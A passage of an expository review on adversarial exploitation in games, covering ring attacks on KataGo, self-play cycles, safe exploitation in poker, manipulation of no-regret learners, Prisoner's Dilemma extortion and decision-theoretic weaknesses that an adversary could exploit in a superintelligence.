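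| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, final adversary | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The result for the vision transformer rules out convolution as the sole cause. Combining convolutional and transformer layers may still help somewhat. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated the two kinds of layer and trained the network on a million human games. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the attack succeeded 24 per cent of the time against this network, compared with about 70 per cent against a purely convolutional network trained on the same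 human games.

However, these games came from an adversary trained against a different program, and the earlier defences also did well on that kind of test. More recent work on learned attacks in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, suggests that such tests can make a defence look much safer than it is. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) describes an experiment with six defences and 432 differently configured attackers, in which the best configurations against one defence did not carry over to the others.

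### Why self-play misses the rings

Some idealised forms of self-play converge to an equilibrium, and the poker program Cepheus came close to one by updating its choices at every decision point. KataGo can't do this for every position in Go. It trains on the positions its own games reach and must generalise to the rest.

Wu explains the failure in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the defence experiments. Go has an enormous variety of situations in which groups of stones race to capture each other, and self-play covers the ordinary ones fairly well. Rings are rare in self-play, and what the network learns about other groups doesn't carry over to them well enough. Rings also vary a great deal in size, in whether the group inside is alive or dead, and in whether they contain another ring. Wu thinks that any one adversary probably finds only one or two of the many flaws, because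 its training doesn't push it to find more once it is winning.

Wu's best guess about the gift attack is instead that the network has learned that the shape in question is safe and applies this too broadly. The shape turns up in normal games, where it is usually harmless, and the rule against repetition almost never affects who wins. When Wu changed this rule in the gift positions, the network's predictions did not change.

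Self-play can also fail because strategies form *cycles*, in which each one beats the next and the last beats the first. Rock-paper-scissors is the smallest example. Suppose the first version of a program always plays rock, and each new version learns only to beat the one before it. The second version plays paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again. Each new version beats the previous one every time, but all are equally exploitable. Cycles cannot occur in a *transitive* game, in which A always beats C if A beats B and B beats C.

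Real games lie somewhere between these extremes. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) compares them to a spinning top whose height represents skill and whose width represents the number of strategies that beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom, among players who lose to almost everyone, widest at intermediate skill, and narrow again near perfect play.

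Some games provably contain very long cycles of strategies, each beating the next. Suppose that each player can pass *n* bits of information to the other through its moves while a win and a loss are both still possible. Then there are 2ⁿ strategies that start by signalling their own number, read the opponent's number, and look up in a shared table which of the two should win. The other then loses deliberately. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle through all 2ⁿ strategies. In tic-tac-toe this gives 47 strategies. In Go, each player can signal through the order in which it fills its own half of the board, which gives a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. No serious player would use any of these strategies, because they throw games, so the theorem mainly concerns play of intermediate skill.

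The narrowing towards perfect play is a hypothesis. Czarnecki and colleagues tested it by sampling about 1,000 programs per game, varying the depth and random choices of standard search methods. They found the expected shape in a range of games, including Go on a 3-by-3 board. Two later studies, *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) and *JiangJun* (2023), found the same shape in records of online chess and xiangqi (Chinese chess). This is good evidence about the strategies that people and ordinary programs use, but the samples don't include opponents trained to exploit a particular player.

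### Does KataGo fit the picture?

The ring adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the ring adversary. Wang and colleagues present this cycle as evidence against the view that cycles become rare as skill rises. If that view were right, there should be few cycles around a program that beats human professionals.

KataGo may not be near the top at all. In the simplest version of the model, strategies form layers, and each strategy beats every strategy in every lower layer. Strategies in a cycle must then share a layer, because otherwise one from a lower layer would have beaten one from a higher layer. That would put KataGo in the same layer as some amateurs. Czarnecki and colleagues don't think real games divide so neatly, and their looser version only requires a higher group of strategies to do at least as well as a lower group when each side mixes its strategies in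 the best way. But in either version, a strategy's place depends on all its possible opponents, including very strange ones.

This saves the hypothesis but makes it less useful. The hypothesis must hold at the very top, because a player with a safe strategy for both colours at least breaks even against everyone and so cannot be part of a cycle. Below that point, however, a program's results against people don't show how high it stands. KataGo could be far stronger than any human in normal play and still be far from the narrow part of the top.

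The picture also suggests a remedy in training against a varied population of opponents instead of a single copy. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that a strategy which beats every member of a sufficiently complete population must belong to a higher group. In their experiments with sampled programs, small populations kept cycling through strategies, while populations above a critical size nearly always converged to the best strategy. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, trained with "exploiters", whose role was to find weaknesses in the main program. But nobody can list all the relevant styles of play in Go, and people had used KataGo for three years before anyone discovered the ring attack.

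### Can more training remove the flaws?

One view is that these are engineering faults that enough of the right training will remove. The strongest evidence is that any fixed attack can be stopped with relatively little computing. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the defender to resist them. New attacks have also become harder to find. The separately trained adversary in the table improved little with further training and won only 4 per cent of its games at 4,096 visits, whereas the original adversary quickly learned to beat the undefended KataGo at that level. Wang and colleagues think it is plausible that much more training of this kind could make exploiting KataGo require too much computing to be practical.

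Methods that need less computation to find attacks would help to test this. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for varied situations where a program plays badly, without training an adversary. A defender could use it to collect many more examples, but an attacker could use it too. Tseng and colleagues also suggest training methods that aim directly at an equilibrium. One of these has worked in the board game Stratego, whose game tree is 10¹⁷⁵ times larger than Go's. But strong results in Stratego don't show that the program would survive a purpose-built attacker, since KataGo also had strong results and still lost to one.

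The other view is that a large game will always have some flaws that a determined searcher can find. New attackers beat every defence that Tseng and colleagues tried, and the best attacker against the nine-round program needed only 26 per cent of the computing that had gone into its target. Most of the successful attacks were still rings. This matters more than the discovery of the gift attack, because it means the defended programs had trained on many rings and still had not learned the general idea, which amateurs pick up easily. If a program has to learn each variant separately, and the number of variants grows exponentially with the number of features that can differ, the defender will never learn them all.

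This claim doesn't hold for all large games, though. The version of poker that Cepheus plays is also very large, yet even a perfect opponent could win almost nothing from Cepheus on average. A game as large as Go makes flaws almost certain in any program that people can build now, but people may not be able to find them with reasonable effort. That depends on how the effort needed to find a new flaw grows as the defender trains on more of the old ones, and nobody has measured this over a wide enough range. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their results don't show how well a late-2026 version of KataGo would resist such attacks.

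For programs trained mainly by self-play, the evidence so far favours the second view. More training has made the attacks take more effort and succeed less often, but the programs still make blunders an amateur would avoid. The attackers did have a large advantage, because they could practise for months against a program with a fixed strategy that did not learn from its defeats. Tseng and colleagues suggest that updating the program while the attacker is still learning might remove this advantage.

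## What a player risks by adapting to its opponent

A program that never changes its strategy gives attackers plenty of time to find a flaw, which is one reason to adapt. Adapting also helps a player gain more against weak opponents, since a safe strategy fails to exploit many of their mistakes. But exploiting those mistakes usually requires departing from the safe strategy, and an opponent who knows how the player adapts may be able to steer its choices.

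### The price of safety

In rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the safe strategy is to play each move a third of the time. It earns exactly 0 on average against everyone, including players with obvious habits. Suppose an opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best response is always to play paper, which wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, earning 0.25 a round on average. But an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win 1 a round.

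A simple compromise is to play paper with probability w and the safe mixture otherwise. The average gain is 0.25w, and the exploitability is w. Both scale with w, so the player always risks four times its average gain.

The player can earn more for the same risk by choosing its mixture more carefully. If it plays rock a third of the time, paper two thirds and scissors never, it earns 1/6 a round on average against this opponent and can lose at most 1/3. The simple compromise with the same exploitability earns only 1/12. The new mixture does better because it includes more rock, which protects the player if the opponent switches to scissors.

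*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) introduced a general method for finding such mixtures, called the *restricted Nash response*. The player starts with a model of its opponent and solves a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p and can otherwise play whatever hurts the player most. The more the player trusts the model, the higher it sets p. In the example above, the method gives the safe mixture when p is below 2/3, the mixture of rock and paper when p is between 2/3 and 8/9, and pure paper when p is above 8/9.

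The trade-off between gain and exploitability can be much better in larger games. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, computed restricted responses for Leduc hold'em, a small poker game that researchers often use for tests. Against an opponent who called too often, a response with p = 0.5 captured 46 per cent of the best response's gain with only 6 per cent of its exploitability. That calculation used a perfect model of the opponent, whereas in practice a player has to build its model from the hands it has seen.

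### How much to risk on a model

In their 2015 work on safe exploitation, Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm suggest that a player should risk only what its opponent has already given away. An opponent gives something away when it makes a move that loses on average against the safe strategy. Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move, a blank that loses to the other three. An opponent who plays the blank against a safe player gives away 1 point. The safe player can then commit to paper for one round, because it will still break even overall if it loses.

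Lucky wins don't count towards this allowance. Consider a player in ordinary rock-paper-scissors who plays the safe mixture in round one, then plays pure paper in round two if it won and the safe mixture again otherwise. An opponent who knows this will answer the paper with scissors. The player's total then averages 0 when it wins or draws the first round and −1 when it loses, so it loses 1/3 of a point on average. The rule never allows any exploitation in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, even against an opponent who always plays rock, because no move loses on average against the safe mixture.

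Li and Huang instead accept a small possible loss, up to a fixed budget per hand. Their method, *confidence-scheduled restricted responses*, compares how often the opponent takes each kind of action with how often an equilibrium player would. It treats a difference as real only when a confidence interval for the opponent's frequency lies well away from the equilibrium figure. It uses these differences to build a model of the opponent that assumes the smallest deviation that fits the data, then computes restricted responses for several values of p. Before playing a response, the program calculates its exact exploitability and rejects the response if that exceeds the budget.

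The table shows results against 24 scripted opponents in Leduc hold'em, with a budget of 0.15 chips a hand. The gains are averages over the last fifth of an 800-hand match. The "all-or-nothing" method plays safely, apart from occasional probes, until it confirms a profitable weakness. It then switches to a full best response to its model of the opponent.

| Method | Gain per hand | Highest exploitability of any strategy played |
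|---|---|---|
| Best response with perfect knowledge of the opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| All-or-nothing | 0.034 | Not certified |
| Half best response to the model, half equilibrium | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response, p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Confidence-scheduled | 0.209 | 0.150 |

The simple half-and-half mixture earned slightly more than the new method but could lose almost fourteen times the budget. Most of the improvement seems to come from using restricted responses at all, since fixing p at 0.5 did nearly as well. The exploitability check adds a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model. In one test, the opponent played badly until the program began to exploit it, then switched to a best response. The program lost an average of 0.009 chips a hand, while the same program without a budget lost 1.25.

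Playing this safely gives up much of the possible profit. The method exploited only 13 of the 24 opponents and earned less than a fifth of what it could have earned with perfect knowledge. Small habits spread over many decisions are slow to confirm. If an opponent takes some action 28 per cent of the time instead of 10, Li and Huang estimate that confirming it takes about a thousand relevant observations, but an 800-hand match provides only tens. The method also works only in games small enough for exploitability to be calculated exactly, which rules out Go.

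### What a good learner should achieve

Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2004), combine these aims in a standard for players that learn during a repeated game. Against a chosen class of opponents, the learner should earn nearly as much as the best response would. Against anyone else, its average payoff should be close to its security level or higher. Against a copy of itself, it should do about as well as in some equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players. It must meet all three requirements within a reasonable number of rounds.

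They give an algorithm that meets the standard when the chosen class is opponents who play the same mixed strategy every round. It begins as a bully, playing the mixed strategy that would give it the highest payoff if the opponent played a best response. If this works poorly, it may start responding to the opponent's past play instead, and it switches to its maximin strategy whenever its average payoff falls too low. In tests across many kinds of games, the algorithm did better than the other methods against every opponent except a copy of itself. A player who bullied throughout did better against that copy, because the algorithm always gave way to the bully in games like Chicken.

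Any player that learns to give its best response has this weakness. Requiring the player to get at least its security level doesn't remove the weakness, because a driver who yields in Chicken still gets that much.

### How an opponent can steer a no-regret learner

A *no-regret* learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer, whatever its opponent does. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, shows that such a learner must randomize, because an opponent who can compute its next move can make that move the wrong one every time. One standard method, *exponential weights*, gives each action a weight that grows with what the action would have earned so far, and plays each action with probability proportional to its weight. With k actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, its average regret after n rounds is at most 2√(ln k / n). For three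 actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 0.02.

In zero-sum games, low average regret protects a learner well. An opponent can beat the value of the game only by an average amount that vanishes over time, as the regret-based proof of the minimax theorem implies. The opponent's total surplus can still grow, however. *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) shows that, against a broad family of learners that includes exponential weights, an opponent who knows the update rule can collect a surplus that grows with the square root of the number of rounds, even if the learner sets its learning rate as well as possible. Playing four times as many rounds doubles the total surplus but halves the surplus per round.

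In general-sum games, the opponent can do better by committing to a strategy. Suppose it announces a mixed strategy and the learner plays its best response. The most the opponent could earn this way is its *commitment value*, which economists call the Stackelberg value. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that, under mild assumptions, an opponent can get arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner by playing a fixed mixed strategy close to the best one to announce. In Chicken, for example, the opponent stands firm every round, and the learner soon yields almost every time.

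An opponent can sometimes earn even more by changing its play over time. The following game is a version of Deng and colleagues' example. The row player is the *optimiser*, who knows how the column player learns. Each cell gives the optimiser's payoff first and the learner's second.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

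The optimiser wants the outcome Bottom and Right, where its payoff is 2. But if it commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0 when the learner chooses Right. Its commitment value is therefore 0.

Now suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always plays the action that would have earned the most so far. The optimiser plays Top for the first 500 rounds and Bottom for the rest. The table shows what each of the learner's actions would have earned in total.

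| After round | Left | Middle | Right | Learner's next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | – |

Middle does so badly in the first half of the game that the learner never plays it in the second half, when it is the best response. The learner plays Right for about 450 rounds while the optimiser plays Bottom, and the optimiser makes 900 points. This simplified learner isn't a no-regret learner in general, but exponential weights and many other no-regret methods also rarely choose an action whose past total is far behind. Deng and colleagues prove that the plan works against all these methods.

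The learner finishes with 0 points, and no single action would have earned it more over the whole game, so its regret is zero. It has also earned its full security level of 0. By those two measures, the optimiser has not exploited it. Yet the optimiser made 900 points, and the learner could have made 450 by playing Middle in the rounds where it played Right.

### Learners that are harder to steer

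*Swap regret* measures that missed gain. It is the difference between what the learner earned and what it would have earned by replacing each action with the best single substitute in all the rounds where it played that action. In the example, the learner's swap regret is 450. A learner with low swap regret would have kept a separate record of the rounds in which it played Right, found that Middle was better in those rounds, and switched.

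Deng and colleagues prove that an optimiser playing against a learner with no swap regret cannot average more than a vanishing amount above its commitment value. This holds because each action the learner played must have been nearly a best response to the optimiser's average play in the rounds where the learner played it. In those rounds, the optimiser therefore earned about as much as it could have by committing to that average, and no commitment can earn more than the commitment value. When the learner has only two actions, ordinary no-regret learning gives the same guarantee.

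*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves the converse. If a learner does not guarantee low swap regret, an optimiser can beat its own commitment value by a fixed amount per round in at least one game.

This protection has two weaknesses. First, the optimiser's commitment value can itself be high. In Chicken it is 1, the highest payoff in the game, so a learner with no swap regret still yields to a rival who always stands firm. Second, the learner's swap regret may fall too slowly. In a game from Hartline's review, the learner loses only 0.01 by choosing the action the optimiser wants, while the optimiser gains 1. If the learner's swap regret is still 0.005 a round, the optimiser can average 0.5 a round even though its commitment value is 0.

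Recent work extends the theory to more realistic games, including Bayesian games, where players have private information, and sequential games such as poker, where they make several decisions in a row. Swap regret is harder to define in these games because different combinations of complete plans can produce the same overall mixture. In *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) propose a version called profile swap regret. They prove that keeping it low is both necessary and sufficient to stop an opponent from beating its commitment value in a broad class of two-player games that includes Bayesian and sequential ones. They also give efficient algorithms for keeping it low.

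A learner with a limited budget, such as an advertiser bidding in repeated auctions, has to decide whether to spend now or save for later, and it cannot guarantee low regret against every possible opponent. Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026), in *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games*, show that it can still prevent manipulation. An optimiser facing their learner can earn no more than it could by committing to at most two phases of play, such as spending heavily at first and frugally later. The learner also has low regret if the optimiser's mixed strategy changes only a few times.

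With several learners, protecting each one separately is not enough. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sellers who use pricing algorithms on a marketplace whose owner can set the rules. Even if every seller's algorithm has no swap regret, the owner may gain by manipulating them together. The sellers can prevent this by using a coordinated set of algorithms, but these must compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. Collina and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, no efficient method can give both this joint protection and low regret in every game.

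Learners can also reduce the optimiser's payoff by learning together. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two no-regret learners in which the optimiser earns less than its commitment value, when that value is calculated on the assumption that the learners respond with a Nash equilibrium. The optimiser can still guarantee itself a lower value, based on the learners' correlated equilibria.

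Finding the best way to steer a learner may also be hard. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that for many common learners in general-sum games, no efficient algorithm can always come close to the optimiser's best possible total, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. This protects the learner only weakly, because an optimiser can profit without the best plan. In the 1,000-round example, it profited by changing its action just once.

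### Extortion in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Regret is calculated as if the opponent's moves were fixed, which can be a mistake when the opponent reacts. Powers and Shoham give the example of Tit-for-Tat, a strategy for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. A no-regret learner learns to defect almost always against it, because defecting is better against any fixed sequence of moves. The learner then earns about 1 per round, when steady cooperation would have earned 3.

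A learner can avoid this by trying whole policies for long stretches and keeping those that score higher. But this makes it vulnerable to *extortion* strategies, which William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012.

Suppose each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The extortioner cooperates with a probability that depends only on the outcome of the previous round. Let p_CD be this probability after a round in which the extortioner cooperated and the victim defected, and define p_CC, p_DC and p_DD in the same way. Let f_CC, f_CD, f_DC and f_DD be the long-run frequencies of the four outcomes.

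Over a long game, the extortioner's rate of cooperation is the same whether we count from this round or the next. So, whatever the victim does,

f_CC(p_CC − 1) + f_CD(p_CD − 1) + f_DC p_DC + f_DD p_DD = 0

Ueda (2023), in *Unexploitable games and unbeatable strategies*, calls this relation Akin's lemma. The extortioner controls the terms that multiply the frequencies, so it can make each term proportional to some combination of the two players' payoffs. The equation then forces that combination to average zero.

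An extortioner who wants three times the victim's surplus over mutual defection chooses this combination:

(own payoff − 1) − 3 × (victim's payoff − 1)

This is −4 after mutual cooperation, −13 when only the extortioner cooperates, 7 when only the victim cooperates, and 0 after mutual defection. Dividing by 26 keeps all the probabilities between 0 and 1, and gives

p_CC = 11/13, p_CD = 1/2, p_DC = 7/26, p_DD = 0

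With these four numbers, the extortioner's average payoff exceeds 1 by exactly three times as much as the victim's. The victim can change how much both players earn but not this ratio. The table shows the average payoffs for victims who cooperate at random with a fixed probability.

| How often the victim cooperates | Victim's average | Extortioner's average |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 |
| 10% of rounds | 1.11 | 1.34 |
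| 50% of rounds | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Every round | 1.91 | 3.73 |

A victim that adjusts its rate of cooperation toward whatever earns it more will keep raising that rate, because each increase improves its average score. It ends up cooperating in every round and earning 1.91, the most anyone can get from this extortioner, while the extortioner earns more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. This works even if the victim has no false beliefs and the extortioner is not very intelligent. An ordinary no-regret learner would be safe from extortion, because it would learn to defect and both players would get about 1.

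A victim who understands the scheme can see that refusing, by always defecting, would lower its own payoff by 0.91 a round and the extortioner's by 2.73. If the extortioner can still change its strategy, it then has a reason to offer better terms, and the two players are bargaining. If the extortioner can't change, or the victim believes it can't, refusing only lowers both payoffs. Understanding the scheme therefore helps when it gives the victim a way to influence the extortioner's future choices. Two players who both use this extortion strategy get 1 each, because each player's surplus can be three times the other's only if both are zero.

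### When nobody can beat an imitator

If the extortioner asks for a surplus equal to the victim's instead of three times as large, the same method can produce Tit-for-Tat, which copies the opponent's previous move. The two players' average payoffs are then equal in the long run, so the copying player does not fall behind.

Ueda calls a strategy *unbeatable* if its average payoff is never below the opponent's, and asks when imitation is unbeatable. Imitate-If-Better, a rule that copies the opponent's last move only after losing to it, is unbeatable in a symmetric two-player game exactly when the game has no cycles like the one in rock-paper-scissors. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can win every round by playing paper against rock, then scissors when the imitator copies paper, then rock when it copies scissors, and so on. Without such cycles, each defeat moves the imitator to a stronger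 action, so it can lose only a limited number of rounds.

An unbeatable strategy can still do badly. Chicken has no such cycle, because it has only two actions. An imitator that yields while its rival stands firm loses one round, then copies the rival and stands firm for good. If the rival never yields, both players get −10 in every later round. In those rounds the imitator does as well as its rival but gets 9 points less than its security level.

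Ueda extends the result to a class of symmetric games with more than two players. In these games, any set of actions the players use includes at least one that never leaves its user behind the others. In the public goods game, for example, players decide whether to pay into a fund that benefits everyone equally, and someone who pays nothing never does worse than the rest. An imitator can't fall behind in the long run in this game either, but if others free-ride, it will learn to do the same.

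Imitation is much less reliable when a player copies someone in a different game. In *Unbeatable imitation of a friend* (Ueda, 2025), Alice and Bob make decisions for the same company in separate but similar markets, apple juice and orange juice. Alice copies Bob and wants to do at least as well as he does. Imitation guarantees this only if the payoff from each action doesn't depend on what competitors do, which is rarely true. Otherwise Alice can make the same choice as Bob and do worse because her competitors behave differently, and copying him gives her no reason to change. Ueda proves that occasional experiments solve this problem in some games, because they let Alice find a better action that Bob isn't using.

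## Whether every strategy has an opponent that beats it

An opponent who knows how a learner updates can steer it. An opponent who has the learner's complete program can also run it to see the learner's next move before choosing a move. One can therefore argue that every deterministic strategy, meaning one that never uses chance, has an opponent that beats it.

### Running the other player's program

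Suppose the row player in repeated matching pennies, who wants the coins to match, uses a deterministic program P. In each round, P reads the record of earlier rounds and outputs heads or tails. The opponent's program runs a copy of P on the same record and plays the opposite of its output. P loses every round, however sophisticated it is, and its average payoff of −1 is below its security level of 0. Logicians call this kind of construction *diagonalisation*.

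Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proves a similar result about predicting sequences of zeros and ones. For any predictor that a computer can run, some computable sequence makes it wrong at every step. For example, suppose a predictor guesses whichever symbol has been more common so far, and guesses 0 after a tie. The simple alternating sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on makes it wrong every time. A cleverer predictor would learn this pattern, but another computable sequence would defeat it.

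The program that generates the losing sequence consists of the predictor plus an instruction to flip its output, so it is only slightly longer than the predictor. Legg measures the complexity of a sequence or predictor by the length of the shortest program for it, and counts a predictor as learning a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n, and about n + 2 log₂ n is enough. A well-built superintelligence could therefore in principle learn every sequence that a much simpler program generates, but it would still fail on some sequence about as complex as itself.

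The construction works only if the opponent has an exact copy of the program P, including any stored data P uses. KataGo's attackers had a copy of its network to practise on, but most rivals in real conflicts don't have this kind of access. The opponent also needs enough computing time to run P before each move, which a much weaker rival would normally lack. The construction fails if P simulates its opponent too, because each program then runs a copy of the other, which runs a copy of the first, and neither ever moves. Every deterministic program has an opponent that beats it, but no deterministic opponent beats every program, because a third program can beat that opponent by simulating it.

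The opponent's win also depends on the victim not randomising. If P tosses a fair coin that the opponent can't foresee, the opponent can learn only the probabilities from a copy of P, and every reply to them averages 0. Legg argues that randomising does not fundamentally help a predictor, because a sequence generator can estimate the predictor's probabilities and always choose the less likely symbol. This holds the predictor to roughly chance level, which is a failure in prediction but is the security level in matching pennies. But a program that takes its "random" numbers from a formula is still deterministic, and still loses to an opponent who knows the formula and its starting value.

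Finally, being predictable must put a player at a disadvantage. Checkers fails this condition because its solution can be deterministic, and an opponent with a complete copy of it can still only draw. For games with simultaneous moves, we can test the condition by comparing what a player can guarantee with its best single action and what it can guarantee by randomizing among actions. The table makes this comparison for the first player in several games. The middle column shows what the best single action earns if the rival chooses the reply that is best for the rival, rather than the one that is worst for the player.

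| Game | Guarantee from one action | One action, if the rival replies in its own interest | Security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Battle of the Sexes | 0 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Chicken | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Demand game | 0 | 9 | 0 |

An opponent who can run a player's program can push the player below its security level only if the first figure is lower than the last. In Chicken and the demand game the two figures are equal, so a deterministic player can be safe even if the opponent knows its whole program. In Battle of the Sexes they differ, but the opponent can exploit this only by always going to the other event, which leaves both players with nothing. The opponent gains by running the program only in the first two games, where the player can protect itself by randomising.

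### A losing problem for any decision theory

Randomising does not help against a similar argument in decision theory. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, supposes that some theory, XDT, never leaves its followers worse off than anyone else in a fair decision problem. An agent may take either of two boxes, but not both. The transparent box holds $1,000. Before filling the opaque box, someone works out what XDT permits in this situation. They leave the box empty if XDT permits taking it, and otherwise put $2,000 in it. The agent knows all this.

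If XDT permits only the transparent box, its followers get $1,000, while an agent with the opposite rule takes the opaque box and gets $2,000. If XDT permits only the opaque box, its followers get nothing, and an agent with the opposite rule gets $1,000. If XDT permits both, or permits choosing at random, the opaque box is again empty, so a follower who might take it does worse on average than an agent who always takes the transparent one. XDT's supporters could add a special rule for this problem, but the amended theory would have a losing problem of its own.

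Skalse argues that the problem is fair because it does not penalize agents for following XDT. Every agent faces the same boxes, the payoff depends only on which box the agent takes, and the person who fills the boxes need not know which theory the agent follows. In *Newcomb's problem*, the best-known puzzle of this family, a predictor fills a box based on what it expects the particular agent to do, so agents with different theories may face different boxes. Skalse's problem requires only that someone can compute what XDT permits, which must be possible if anyone is to follow it.

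Skalse finds two other replies more promising. The first is that the two agents do not face the same problem. They see the same boxes, but an agent who knows they follow XDT can infer what the opaque box holds if they take it, and a follower of another theory infers something different. If two agents face the same problem only when they have the same beliefs, nobody has outperformed XDT. But this standard would also rule out many comparisons in Newcomb's problem, where agents who know their own theories can likewise infer what is in the box.

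The other reply is that XDT is right to recommend the transparent box, because its followers would get nothing if it recommended the opaque one. Skalse worries that the other agent isn't wrong to take the opaque box either, so the rational choice would depend on which theory the agent already holds.

The second reply matters more for the question of exploitation. Agents who follow a theory that recommends the transparent box get $1,000, the most that anyone could guarantee without knowing what the opaque box holds. They miss the $2,000 that a different kind of agent would have got, but nobody has pushed them below their security level. The argument shows that no decision theory does best in every problem, much as most games have no dominant strategy.

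### The dilemma of the fixed demand

The demand game leads to the same conclusion with a less contrived opponent, a rock with "9" painted on it, which always demands 9 of the 10 units. We can then consider what any agent X does against the rock.

Suppose X always gives way to the rock by naming 1. If X plays a copy of itself, the two copies share at most 10, so by symmetry X averages at most 5. The rock would get 9 in X's place. Now suppose X sometimes names something other than 1 against the rock. It then averages less than 1, while an agent who always named 1 would get 1. Either way, there is a game in which some other agent would earn more in X's place.

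This argument is mainly against *logical decision theory*, a family of theories in which an agent chooses as if its choice set the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. Supporters hoped that such an agent would never regret its own theory, because it could always act as the most successful kind of agent would. This can fail in the case of the rock, since an opponent may give way to a real rock but refuse an agent that demands 9 because it has calculated that rocks do well. Copying the rock's demand then doesn't get the agent the rock's result.

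Defenders of the theory reply that such a game is unfair. They call a problem fair if the payoffs depend only on what an agent chooses, or would choose in other situations, and not on how it arrives at its choices. A game is therefore unfair if the opponent treats a rock and a calculating agent differently when both demand 9. This definition is reasonable, but it excludes many games between capable agents, who do care why others make their demands. A theory that is best only in fair problems may therefore offer no assurance when two such agents meet.

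Another objection is that the argument changes what X is compared with. If X gives way, the comparison is with the rock, in a game against X. If X refuses, the comparison is with a more yielding agent, in a game against the rock. No single agent does better than X in both games, and the rock gets nothing against another rock. So the argument does not show what X should have been instead.

Which agent does better overall depends on the opponents they meet. Suppose X gives way to rocks and splits evenly with its copies, and a fraction r of the players each agent meets are rocks. X then averages 5 − 4r and a rock averages 9 − 9r, so rocks do better when they make up less than four fifths of those players.

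A third objection is that this is only a *no-free-lunch* result, meaning that for any method, another does better in some environment. Calling X irrational because a rock once beat it would then be like calling someone irrational for not buying the winning lottery ticket. This seems right as a point about rationality, and it also applies to Skalse's boxes. But the rock is a more practical worry, because someone has to build Skalse's problem around a particular theory, whereas stubborn demands are common. A capable agent can lose to a stubborn demand precisely because it correctly predicts that the other side won't back down.

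### Achilles heels in a superintelligence

None of these arguments shows that a real superintelligence would have a weakness that people could exploit. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, proposes the *Achilles heel hypothesis* that even a superintelligent system can have a stable but mistaken decision-making principle that leads it to make obviously bad choices in rare, adversarial situations. A weakness counts as an Achilles heel only if design or training can introduce it, it lasts, it causes failures in some unusual situations, and it does little harm in ordinary ones.

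Casper surveys nine candidates. One is *causal decision theory*, which judges each act by what it would cause. A reliable predictor puts −$1 in the box it expects an agent to choose and $3 in another, then offers the agent a choice between them. If the agent thinks the chance that the first box holds the −$1 is p, it values that box at 3 − 4p and the other at 4p − 1. These values add up to 2, so at least one box always looks worth $1 or more. The agent therefore keeps playing and loses a dollar each round. This is the diagonal opponent again, and the same remedy works. An agent who chose by tossing a coin that the predictor couldn't foresee would gain $1 a round on average. An agent that understood the set-up could also decline to play.

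Another candidate is refusing to assign probabilities to quantities the agent knows nothing about. Such an agent might hold one of two envelopes, knowing that each contains at least $8 and that one contains twice as much as the other. If its envelope contains X, it may reason that the other is equally likely to contain 2X or X/2, which averages 1.25X. That is at least $2 more than it has, so it pays a dollar to swap. The same reasoning then makes it pay another dollar to swap back, which is a money pump. Casper also describes agents that put off a reward forever because waiting always looks better. For example, an agent might own a store of value that doubles at every step but costs a fixed amount to maintain. If it treats the future as endless, it would keep paying and never collect.

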